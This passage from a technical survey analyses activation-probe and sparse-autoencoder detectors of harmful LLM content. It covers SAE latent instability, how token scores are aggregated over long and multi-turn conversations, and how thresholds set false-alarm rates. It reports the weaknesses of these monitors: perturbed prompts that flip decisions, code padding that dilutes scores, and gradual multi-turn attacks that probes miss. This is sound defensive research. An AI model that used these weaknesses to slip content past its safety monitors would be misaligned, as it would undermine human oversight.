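where $w_1$ is the component's share of the variation. Suppose the component accounts for 99% and the SAE leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained. It then misses 20% of everything outside the component, which is where information about harm is likely to be. In Qwen2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the rest unexplained.

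The dominant component also makes latents unstable. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the activation (10, 0) exactly as 10 × (1, 0), or as 8.33 × (0.6, 0.8) + 8.33 × (0.6, −0.8), where the second coordinates cancel. If $k$ is at least 2, training favors neither, so two SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different latents for the same component. A sparsity penalty favors the first reconstruction, because its latent values sum to 10 rather than 16.7.

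To measure this instability, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions got worse without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The remedy is to remove the first component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and reduced the error outside the component by up to a third.

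The repair made almost no difference to probe accuracy, though. Delisle and Tan fitted probes that used 20 latents to four tasks on sentiment, emotion and news topics. On every model, average accuracy with the repaired SAEs was within one percentage point of accuracy with the standard ones. None of the tasks concerned harm, and the comparison did not include ordinary probes.

The flaw also cannot explain the earlier negative results on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues used published SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and Delisle and Tan found that both collections are nearly free of it. In these SAEs, the typical error outside the first component was only 2% to 5% larger than the reported error. Better reconstruction may still help detectors on models such as Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody has yet shown that it helps them detect harmful content.

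### Naming and pruning latents

A less accurate SAE probe could still be useful if it showed engineers what their detector responds to. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where SAE probes had performed poorly on altered texts. They took the eight latents with the largest gaps, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. On the "living room" task, the top-ranked latent responded to mentions of living rooms and the bottom-ranked one to objects and materials in scientific experiments.

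Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, which is small compared with what the probes had lost on those texts. Pruning removes latents irrelevant to the task, but it can't fix a relevant latent that doesn't respond to French. The paper contradicts itself on the third task, reporting a gain from pruning but then concluding that the task needs all eight latents.

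The automatic descriptions of latents can also be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An engineer who pruned latents by their descriptions would have removed the best one for the task. Reading the texts that activate a latent is a safer way to decide what it represents.

Latents did help expose faults in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82 but activated mostly on punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent's predictions often differed from the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong.

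An ordinary probe could have revealed both faults. When the researchers ran the logistic regression for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it gave its highest scores to punctuation. But the latents have practical advantages. Many published latents already have descriptions online, and a list of latents can show separate influences on a detector that an ordinary probe combines in one score.

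On the grammar dataset, the single latent was also better than logistic regression at classifying the sentences with wrong labels. This is plausible because the latent formed without any labels, so it couldn't have learned their errors. This could also help with policy data, where annotators often disagree, but the tests with randomly flipped labels found no such benefit on average.

### Tracing a wrong decision to a few latents

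Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to investigate a harm detector's individual errors. They trained SAE probes on WildGuardMix prompts for two models, then changed the test prompts without changing the request. They added irrelevant sentences or a competing harmless task, wrapped the prompt in a new format or instruction, inserted punctuation, or replaced minor words. They kept the probes and their thresholds fixed.

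| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a non-zero weight | 415 | 862 |
| AUROC on original prompts | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Lowest AUROC after any kind of change | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| Harmful original prompts missed | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmless original prompts flagged | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Decisions altered, by kind of change | 4.2% to 8.0% | 5.5% to 9.5% |

AUROC barely changed, but up to one decision in eleven did, even though the request was the same. AUROC can stay nearly constant when decisions change because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Mei and Ma didn't test an ordinary probe on the same prompts, so their results don't show whether SAE probes are more or less stable than ordinary ones, and they don't change the conclusion from the earlier comparisons.

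Because the probe is linear in the latents, the change in its score is exactly the sum of the contributions of individual latents:

$$\text{change in score} = \sum_j w_j \,\Delta z_j$$

Suppose three latents have weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and adding an irrelevant sentence changes their values by −0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. These changes contribute −1.2, −0.3 and 0.1 to the score, which falls by 1.4. A harmful prompt that was 1.0 above the threshold is now 0.4 below it, so the detector misses it. Restoring the first latent to its original value would raise the score by 1.2 and put the prompt back above the threshold.

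To find the latents responsible for the probe's errors, Mei and Ma made five versions of a prompt, each with the same kind of change. They kept latents that responded in at least four versions and moved in a consistent direction, then selected up to 20 with the largest average change. In a test on ten more versions, restoring the selected latents to their original values reversed about 72% of the probe's errors on both models. Restoring the same number of latents that were unstable across the whole collection of prompts reversed only 7% on Gemma and 2% on Llama.

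The selected latents differ from prompt to prompt, so an engineer can't simply remove the same 20 from the detector. On average, the selected latents contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the latents with the largest weights, which an engineer would check first. This is because a latent with a large weight contributes nothing to the change if its value stays the same.

This kind of analysis requires the original prompt and its correct label, so it suits reviewing known mistakes rather than live monitoring. Using it to improve a detector can also be hard. Mei and Ma retrained their probes with extra examples, favouring prompts whose latents had changed most. The new probes missed somewhat fewer harmful prompts than probes retrained on randomly chosen examples, but AUROC didn't consistently improve.

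An organisation can use SAEs this way without running them in its live detector. It can flag texts with an ordinary probe and run an SAE only on a sample of the probe's errors, to look for latents that are unusually active in them. It should use the same SAE for every review, because many of the names given to one SAE's latents would have no match in another. Delisle and Tan found that even after their repair, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a close counterpart in a second training run.

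## How do scores for single tokens become a verdict on a long conversation?

A detector has to reach one verdict on a whole conversation, but the model produces an activation for every token. Many of the detectors described so far use only the last token of a short prompt. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, a disallowed passage may be only ten tokens long and far from the end, so the detector has to score every token and combine the scores with an *aggregation* rule. Averaging the scores can hide a short passage in a long text, while taking the highest score raises more false alarms as the text gets longer.

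### Six aggregation rules

Let $z_t$ be the score that a linear probe gives to token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. The three simplest rules use the last score, the mean or the maximum:

$$s_{\text{last}} = z_T, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_t z_t$$

The mean is useful in practice because an engineer can colour each word by its score to see which words raised the average, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

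An *exponential moving average* (EMA) goes through the text in order and blends each new score with the average so far. The text's score is the highest value that the average reaches:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}, \qquad s_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t e_t$$

An *attention probe* computes a weighted mean. It learns a second vector $q$, which determines how much each activation $x_t$ counts:

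$$s_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{q \cdot x_t}\, z_t}{\sum_t e^{q \cdot x_t}}$$

A *rolling-window* rule averages every run of $M$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$s_{\text{window}} = \max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens form a disallowed passage and score 5 each, and the other 9,990 score −1 each. A second text of the same length is allowed, but a single technical term in it scores 5 and everything else scores −1. The threshold is 0. The EMA uses $\alpha = 0.5$, the window covers ten tokens, and the attention probe gives each token a weight of $e^{z_t}$.

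| Rule | Disallowed passage of ten tokens | One harmless term |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.994 | −0.999 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| EMA | 4.99 | 2 |
| Attention | 0.73 | −0.77 |
| Rolling window | 5 | −0.4 |

Only the attention probe and the rolling window classify both texts correctly. Lowering the threshold wouldn't make the mean reliable, because the passage moves it by just 0.006, and harmless texts on different subjects probably differ by far more than that. A single token can determine the maximum. The EMA is nearly as sensitive, because an $\alpha$ of 0.5 smooths the scores only about as much as a three-token window.

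The attention probe classifies the first text correctly only because the text isn't longer. If the text had 100,000 tokens, the probe's score would fall to −0.77, because there would be ten times as many ordinary tokens, each with a small weight. The ten-token window would still score 5.

On short texts, rules that use the whole conversation can do better. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. The best rules were the mean, attention and a variant of attention that weights tokens by their own scores. The last token did consistently badly. The maximum and a 40-token rolling window came close to the best rules only on medical text. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so there may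 be no single passage for a window to find. The texts were also short, averaging about 300 tokens according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026).

### Why false alarms increase with length

A rule that takes a maximum gives a long text more chances to cross the threshold by accident. Suppose each window of a harmless text has a false-alarm chance of 1 in 100,000, the text has 100,000 windows, and the windows are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

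$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

The same detector would flag only 0.1% of harmless texts with 100 windows, so a test on short texts wouldn't reveal the problem. Keeping false alarms at 1% on the long texts would require the chance of a false alarm per window to be about 1 in 10 million. That requires a higher threshold, which would make the detector miss more disallowed content.

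Real windows aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share most of their tokens and a harmless text on a harmless subject tends to score low throughout. The true rate should be lower than 63%, but only a test on long texts can show by how much.

### The Gemini probes on texts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran such a test in their January 2026 study of cyber-misuse probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set contained 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Their overview of the data also lists hard negatives among the training texts, but the table of counts doesn't include any. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens each, and most of the probes were trained without any long texts.

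They built the long test texts by combining short requests, harmful or harmless, with whole code repositories. The harmless texts average more than 900,000 tokens. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation texts, which were also all short. They used the same validation texts to set the threshold, giving most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

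The probe selected for further experiments combines two of the rules above. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest mean. The table also includes MultiMax, which replaces the attention weights with a plain maximum. MultiMax has several *heads*, or sets of learned weights. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up.

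| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
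| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks and flagged almost no long harmless texts, as we would expect if the surrounding code dilutes every score. When Kramár and colleagues trained probes with attention weights but used the maximum at test time, the probes missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless texts.

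The selected probe largely avoids both problems. At most nine other tokens in a window can dilute a token's score, however long the text is. The probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary requests rose only from 0.7% on short texts to 1.23% on long ones, far less than the calculation for independent windows would suggest. The published rates come from fairly few texts. The 1.23% corresponds to ten of 812 long harmless texts, and the percentages for long attacks fit a set of 231, of which the probe would have missed seven.

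Training the attention probe on long texts also solved the problem, with an overall error similar to the windowed probe's, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short texts. If Gemini's activations had 4,096 numbers each, like those of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a single text of a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes at one layer. The full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of the processors used for training, so the team had to build a system that moved data in and out during training. The windowed probe didn't need any long training texts.

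An automated search also produced a design that uses maxima. Kramár and colleagues gave a simple attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best of about 2,500 designs used both the highest and the lowest value across the tokens. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless texts. But the search used feedback from some long texts, so its success is weaker evidence that short texts are enough.

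### Conversations that become harmful gradually

The selected probe still missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks, synthetic conversations in which the malicious purpose becomes clear only over several turns. The attention probe trained on long texts missed 29.34% of them, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

The EMA probe missed only 5.41% of the attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of similar harmless conversations about security, so it appears to have responded mostly to the subject. The percentages are consistent with a set of just 61 harmless conversations, of which the selected probe would have flagged seven (11.48%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same conversations, missed 13.51% of the attacks and flagged 19.67% of the harmless ones, so the task is also hard for a full language model.

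A probe with a ten-token window can still use earlier turns, because each activation can carry information from all the tokens before it. But 41 examples may be too few for the probe to learn how a gradual change of purpose appears in the activations.

### When windows aren't enough

Activations also change with the length of the text, and a better aggregation rule can't fully correct for this. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a detector that compares a text's last-token activations with those of 50 allowed and 50 disallowed reference texts. Averaged over two small models, its AUROC on general harmful content was 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for texts of more than 1,000.

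Replacing the short reference texts with longer ones raised the second figure to 0.722. Scoring the activation at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828, while taking only the highest score gave 0.815. The longer reference texts therefore improved the figure more than the new aggregation rule did. However, the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text, so this didn't test whether the method could find a short harmful passage.

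On a second task, the model received a long passage followed by a question and an answer, and the detector had to judge whether the passage supported the answer. Using windows to score several positions lowered AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, because activations from before the answer can't show whether the answer is wrong.

The same applies to rules about an agent's reply, such as the discount rule, because windows in the customer's request can't show whether the agent will break the rule.

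### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The Gemini study covers only prompts. A detector that is meant to stop a harmful reply has to update its verdict after every new token, without seeing the rest. An attention probe can do this cheaply. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only its current average $A$ and the total weight so far. When a new token arrives, the average becomes

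$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(z_t - A_{t-1})$$

where $\beta_t$ is the new token's share of the total weight. This share tends to shrink as the conversation grows, so a harmful passage affects the average less if it comes late. In an EMA, the newest token's share is always $\alpha$.

Anthropic's probes use an EMA when they run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained them to detect harmful content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main version is a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. For each token, it joins the activations from all layers into one vector, whereas the Gemini probes use one layer.

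Training is difficult because each example has a single label for the whole exchange between user and model. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless questions, but only one goes on to produce harmful content. If every token counts equally, training pushes the predicted probability of harm towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. First, they replace each token's score with the mean of the last $M = 16$ scores, so that one odd token has less influence:

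$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Second, they weight the training loss towards the positions where the probe finds the most evidence of harm. If $y$ is the exchange's label and $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, the total is

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar{z}_u/\tau}}$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are, and the main probe uses $\tau = 1$. If a harmful exchange has 900 opening positions with a smoothed score of −4 and 100 later positions with a score of 4, the opening gets only 0.3% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty.

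In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates training on false alarms. If 990 positions score −4 and ten score 4, those ten get 97% of the weight, so training mainly lowers their scores. This suits a detector that stops a reply at the first position it flags, since one false alarm blocks a harmless answer.

When the finished probe runs, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token mean because it requires storing only one number. An EMA with an $\alpha$ of about 0.12 smooths roughly as much as the 16-token mean. The Gemini study's EMA used 0.5, which smooths less and may explain part of that probe's high false-alarm rate.

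### Which parts of the training method matter

Cunningham and colleagues tested each part of the method on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to get past a model's safeguards. They set every threshold so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then measured how often harmful replies got through.

| Part of the method | What they compared | Result |
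|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and weighting | Neither, one or both | Either one helped, and both together did best |
| Window length | No smoothing up to long windows | Best at about 16 tokens |
| Layers | All layers or fewer | All layers did best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding |
| Loss | Weighted loss or two losses based on the highest score so far | The weighted loss did best |

A loss based on the highest score does worse partly because only one position per prediction affects the weights, so the probe learns little from the rest. One of the two alternatives starts with ordinary scores and gradually moves to the highest score to reduce this problem, but the weighted loss still did better.

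The 1.4% may be too low, because Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the probe flags the exchange at any point, even if harmful text has already appeared. They also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe would perform on texts as long as those in the Gemini study.

### Harmless technical conversations

Smoothing doesn't remove all false alarms caused by vocabulary. He and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, found that probes trained this way still flag harmless scientific conversations because a few technical terms can dominate the score. They changed the training so that the score for an exchange is the mean of its eight highest-scoring windows:

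$$s = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top }8} \bar{z}_t$$

They also added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. On chemical-weapons data, the two changes raised AUROC, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 1.7 to 2.8 points on three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 2.8-point gain was about as large as the variation between training runs.

The improvement more likely comes from training, where every update now draws on several positions instead of mostly one. He and colleagues attribute it to requiring several windows to support a verdict, but the windows overlap, so one passage can supply all eight of the top-scoring windows. For the ten-token passage in the earlier example, the best 16-token window scores 2.75 and the mean of the best eight is 2.70. A single odd term appears in 16 windows, so it gets the same score under both rules.

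The choice of activations made a larger difference. On the chemical-weapons data, using the output of each layer's feed-forward part instead of the full activation raised the same measure by 6.6 to 12 points.

Long professional conversations full of specialist terms remained a problem. Many separate windows in such a conversation can score high, so requiring more high-scoring windows doesn't distinguish it from a sustained harmful request.

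## How is the threshold set, and how many false alarms follow?

Operators usually set the threshold by scoring labelled texts with the detector and applying a rule that weighs missed violations against false alarms. A rule that works well on a test set can work badly in deployment, where disallowed content is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is disallowed, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces more than a hundred false alarms for each violation it catches.

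### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of them disallowed. A detector with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 80% catches 80 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on its false-positive rate (FPR) among the other 999,900.

| FPR | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
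| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

At an FPR of 1%, a reviewer has to read about 126 flagged conversations to find one violation. At 0.05%, which is also the share of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' latest system flagged, the reviewer has to read about seven. Even a perfect TPR would add only 20 correct flags to each row, so improving the ratio depends almost entirely on lowering the FPR.

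This problem doesn't show up in results on balanced test sets, which have equal numbers of allowed and disallowed texts. On such a set, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 88%, but on the million conversations its F1 is 1.6% at the same threshold.

### Three rules for choosing a threshold

The whitening detector of Rachmil and colleagues uses the threshold that maximises Youden's statistic:

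$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - (\text{miss rate} + \text{FPR})$$

Youden's rule gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In the example, a point of misses is one violating conversation and a point of false alarms is 9,999 allowed ones. The rule therefore suits this service only if missing a violation is about 10,000 times as bad as flagging an allowed conversation.

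A second rule fixes the FPR in advance. The operator sorts the scores of allowed texts and places the threshold so that only the chosen share lies above it. With 10,000 allowed texts and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes at the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten texts above it. The operator needs no examples of violations to apply this rule, but can't tell from it how many violations the detector will miss.

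Cunningham and colleagues follow this second rule by setting thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This fixes the share of all conversations flagged, which is close to the FPR when violations are rare. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 is disallowed, correct flags can make up at most a tenth of the flagged 0.1%. An operator can therefore apply the rule to unlabelled traffic.

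Three of their systems with thresholds set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. WildChat apparently triggers somewhat more false alarms than production traffic does, so users got fewer refusals than expected. For a detector that only passes suspicious cases to a second detector, they instead chose a threshold that flags the vast majority of known attacks, since a false alarm there doesn't block anyone.

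The third rule minimises a weighted average of error rates. If $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the operator chooses the threshold with the lowest

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. They set the threshold on validation texts that include no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affects only the test error used to compare detectors. Under the other two weights, one percentage point in the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten percentage points in the miss rate. If one conversation in 10,000 is disallowed, a single miss therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm.

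The rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose a detector has two possible thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 0.1% |
| Youden's statistic | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weighted error (50 and 5) | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Violations caught in the million | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms in the million | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

Youden's rule selects the low threshold, which catches 15 more violations than the high one but raises about 99,000 more false alarms, or 6,600 for each extra violation caught. A target FPR of 0.1% and the weighted error both select the high threshold.

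Youden's rule is reasonable for DynaBench, where nearly half the conversations are violations. But whitening had an FPR of 14% to 17% in the five largest categories, which in deployment would mean at least 140,000 false alarms per million compliant conversations. Rachmil and colleagues point out that an operator can aim for a lower FPR instead, but they leave testing such thresholds systematically to future work.

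### What AUROC leaves out

Most operators would choose a threshold that gives an FPR below 1%. On the curve of TPR against FPR, this range covers a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. One detector could catch every violation in this range and another none, yet their AUROCs might differ by just 0.01.

Llorente-Saguer measured both quantities for directions that detect harmful prompts in 12 small models. The figures are averages over the models.

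| Method | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |

The AUROCs differ by 0.007 and the TPRs by 0.091, which is 13 times as much. In the example of one million conversations, the first method would catch about 80 violations and the second about 71, and each would raise 9,999 false alarms. Among individual models with an AUROC of at least 0.96, the TPR varied by up to 34 points. In the same study, ShieldGemma, a guard model with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR.

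Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting the TPR at a low FPR as standard, and these results support him. But the measure uses the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the test texts themselves, whereas an operator has to set the threshold beforehand and may get a different FPR. His test set has only 750 harmless prompts, so the seven or eight with the highest scores determine the threshold. A third of the 750 are hard negatives, which probably raises the threshold and makes the TPR lower than it would be on ordinary traffic.

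### How many allowed texts a low rate requires

A test can't establish an FPR of 0.1% with a few hundred allowed texts, even if the detector flags none of them. If the true FPR is $p$, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent texts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no false alarms in 3,000 texts, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. A bound of 0.05% takes 6,000 texts without a false alarm, and 0.01% takes 30,000. These numbers are minimums, because even a good detector will usually raise some false alarms. If the true rate is 0.05%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 texts is only 22%. With one false alarm, the operator needs about 4,700 texts to reach the same 0.1% bound.

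Few of the published tests are large enough for such claims:

- DynaBench has 543 conversations, slightly more than half of them compliant. A detector that flagged none of the compliant ones could still have an FPR of about 1%.
- Rachmil and colleagues set each category's threshold with at most 20 compliant examples. A threshold that flags none of 20 is compatible with an FPR of up to 14%, so the rates of 14% to 17% on DynaBench are less surprising than they look.
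- In the Gemini study, the attention probe trained on short texts flagged none of 812 long harmless texts. The upper bound is 0.37%, or 3,700 false alarms in a million such texts.
- The same study has 33,132 ordinary short prompts in its test set. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of them, and the margin of error is only about 0.1 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the texts are independent and resemble the traffic the detector will be used on. Three thousand messages from 50 users contain much less information than three thousand messages each from a different user, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other.

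An operator also can't tell from the texts used to set the threshold what FPR it will produce on new texts. Suppose the operator has 1,000 allowed texts and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, aiming for an FPR of about 0.1%. The FPR on new texts will average 0.1%, but one time in twenty it will be above 0.3%. If the operator instead aims for 1% and uses the tenth-highest score, the true FPR will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The operator needs a separate set of allowed texts to measure the true FPR.

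### False alarms on hard negatives

A single false positive rate averages over users with very different risks of a false alarm, so Kramár and colleagues report hard negatives separately. Their short hard negatives are harmless security requests selected and labelled by experts, such as questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or requests to check code for vulnerabilities.

The selected probe flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 11.48% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. If a security analyst asks 20 questions like the short hard negatives, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%. In practice, errors on similar questions probably occur together, so some analysts would trigger the detector much more often than others.

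The hard-negative rates are imprecise because the samples are small. The 6.71% matches 10 flags in 149 requests, and with only 61 multi-turn conversations, the true rate for those could be roughly 5% to 22%. The 0.7% rate comes from ordinary prompts that were all about coding, which is closer to cyber-security than the non-coding prompts used to set the threshold. A service with mostly non-technical users might therefore see a lower rate.

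Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the detectors missed too many attacks. They report results with both weights.

| Selected probe design | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Long harmless texts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
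| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |

With the lower weight, false alarms fell by at least two-thirds in every category, while misses on short attacks nearly doubled and misses on long attacks more than tripled. The threshold may not explain all of this, because the weights also determine which of 100 training runs has the lowest validation error. The two columns may therefore describe different probes of the same design. The trade is more worthwhile for an operator who blocks flagged users than for one who sends flagged conversations to a second check.

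Two detectors with the same FPR on ordinary traffic can flag hard negatives at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set a linear probe and two separate classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Among the harmless inputs that Sadhu and colleagues used, the Internal Compliance Score flagged 18% of ordinary instructions and 44% of the hard negatives in XSTest. Many such errors may come from the detectors responding to certain trigger words, rather than from where the threshold is set.

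### Why thresholds transfer worse than directions

A direction can rank texts equally well in two domains even if all scores are higher in one of them. Suppose compliant texts in one domain have a mean score of 0, violating texts have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives an FPR of 5%. The operator then applies the same direction and threshold to other domains where every score is shifted by one unit.

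| Domain | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 5% | 91% |
| All scores 1 higher | 0.98 | 26% | 99% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.98 | 0.4% | 64% |

A shift like this could come from a different text format or more technical vocabulary. AUROC doesn't change, because the ranking within each domain stays the same.

Sadhu and colleagues tested this by fitting the direction on one of their 20 regulatory domains and applying it to another, for all 380 ordered pairs. The direction transferred well, with a mean AUROC of 0.943 in the new domains compared with 0.952 in the original ones. No pair fell below 0.79.

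A threshold set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% in one domain gave a median FPR of 7% in other domains, which many operators could accept. But in the worst twentieth of domain pairs, the FPR was at least 26% to 31%, depending on whether domains with few texts are included. An operator who moves a threshold to a new domain won't know in advance whether that domain is one of the bad cases.

When the detector had to catch 95% of violations, its false positive rate averaged 27.7% within a domain and 34.7% across domains, and reached 77% to 94% in the worst 5% of pairs. The paper's main text cites the 77% to 94% range without explaining that it describes these extreme cases. The average rate rises by only seven points across domains, but even the within-domain rate is too high for a detector that screens all traffic.

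A new threshold can repair much of the damage without any change to the detector. Sadhu and colleagues tested guard models on regulatory cases, which the guards weren't trained to judge. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its original threshold it flagged only about 8% of violations. Its F1 rose from 0.158 to 0.766 with a threshold chosen on ten labelled pairs, and to 0.804 with all the available calibration data. (One summary table in the paper gives 0.804 as the result for ten pairs, but the detailed results contradict this.)

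Half of these cases are violations, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The improvement from 0.158 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.580 after recalibration with all the data, because it didn't rank violations above other cases reliably enough for a new threshold to help much.

Ten pairs can correct a threshold that is badly wrong, but they are far too few to establish a low FPR. Fixing the share of flagged texts is more practical for this purpose, because the operator can collect thousands of unlabelled conversations from the new domain. A sudden change in the share of flagged traffic is also an easily monitored sign that the scores have shifted. But the share also rises when users send more disallowed requests, and an automatic adjustment would then let more of them through, so the operator should read some of the flagged texts before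 raising the threshold.

### Reading scores as probabilities

Many detectors report a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score can be used as one only if it matches how often texts with that score are disallowed, so about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 should be violations. This is a stricter requirement than knowing the FPR at a threshold. If the operator squared every score and the threshold, the detector would flag exactly the same texts, but the scores would no longer be usable as probabilities.

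A common way to turn raw scores into probabilities is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $c$, to labelled texts:

$$p = \sigma(a\,s + c)$$

Sadhu and colleagues applied it to the Internal Compliance Score. They measured the calibration error by grouping texts by predicted probability, comparing each group's average prediction with its actual share of violations, and averaging the gaps. The error was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains, so in a new domain the predicted probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

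Even good probabilities from a balanced dataset are wrong for traffic in which violations are rare. If the share of violations changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and the texts within each class stay the same, the correct probability changes from $p$ to $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

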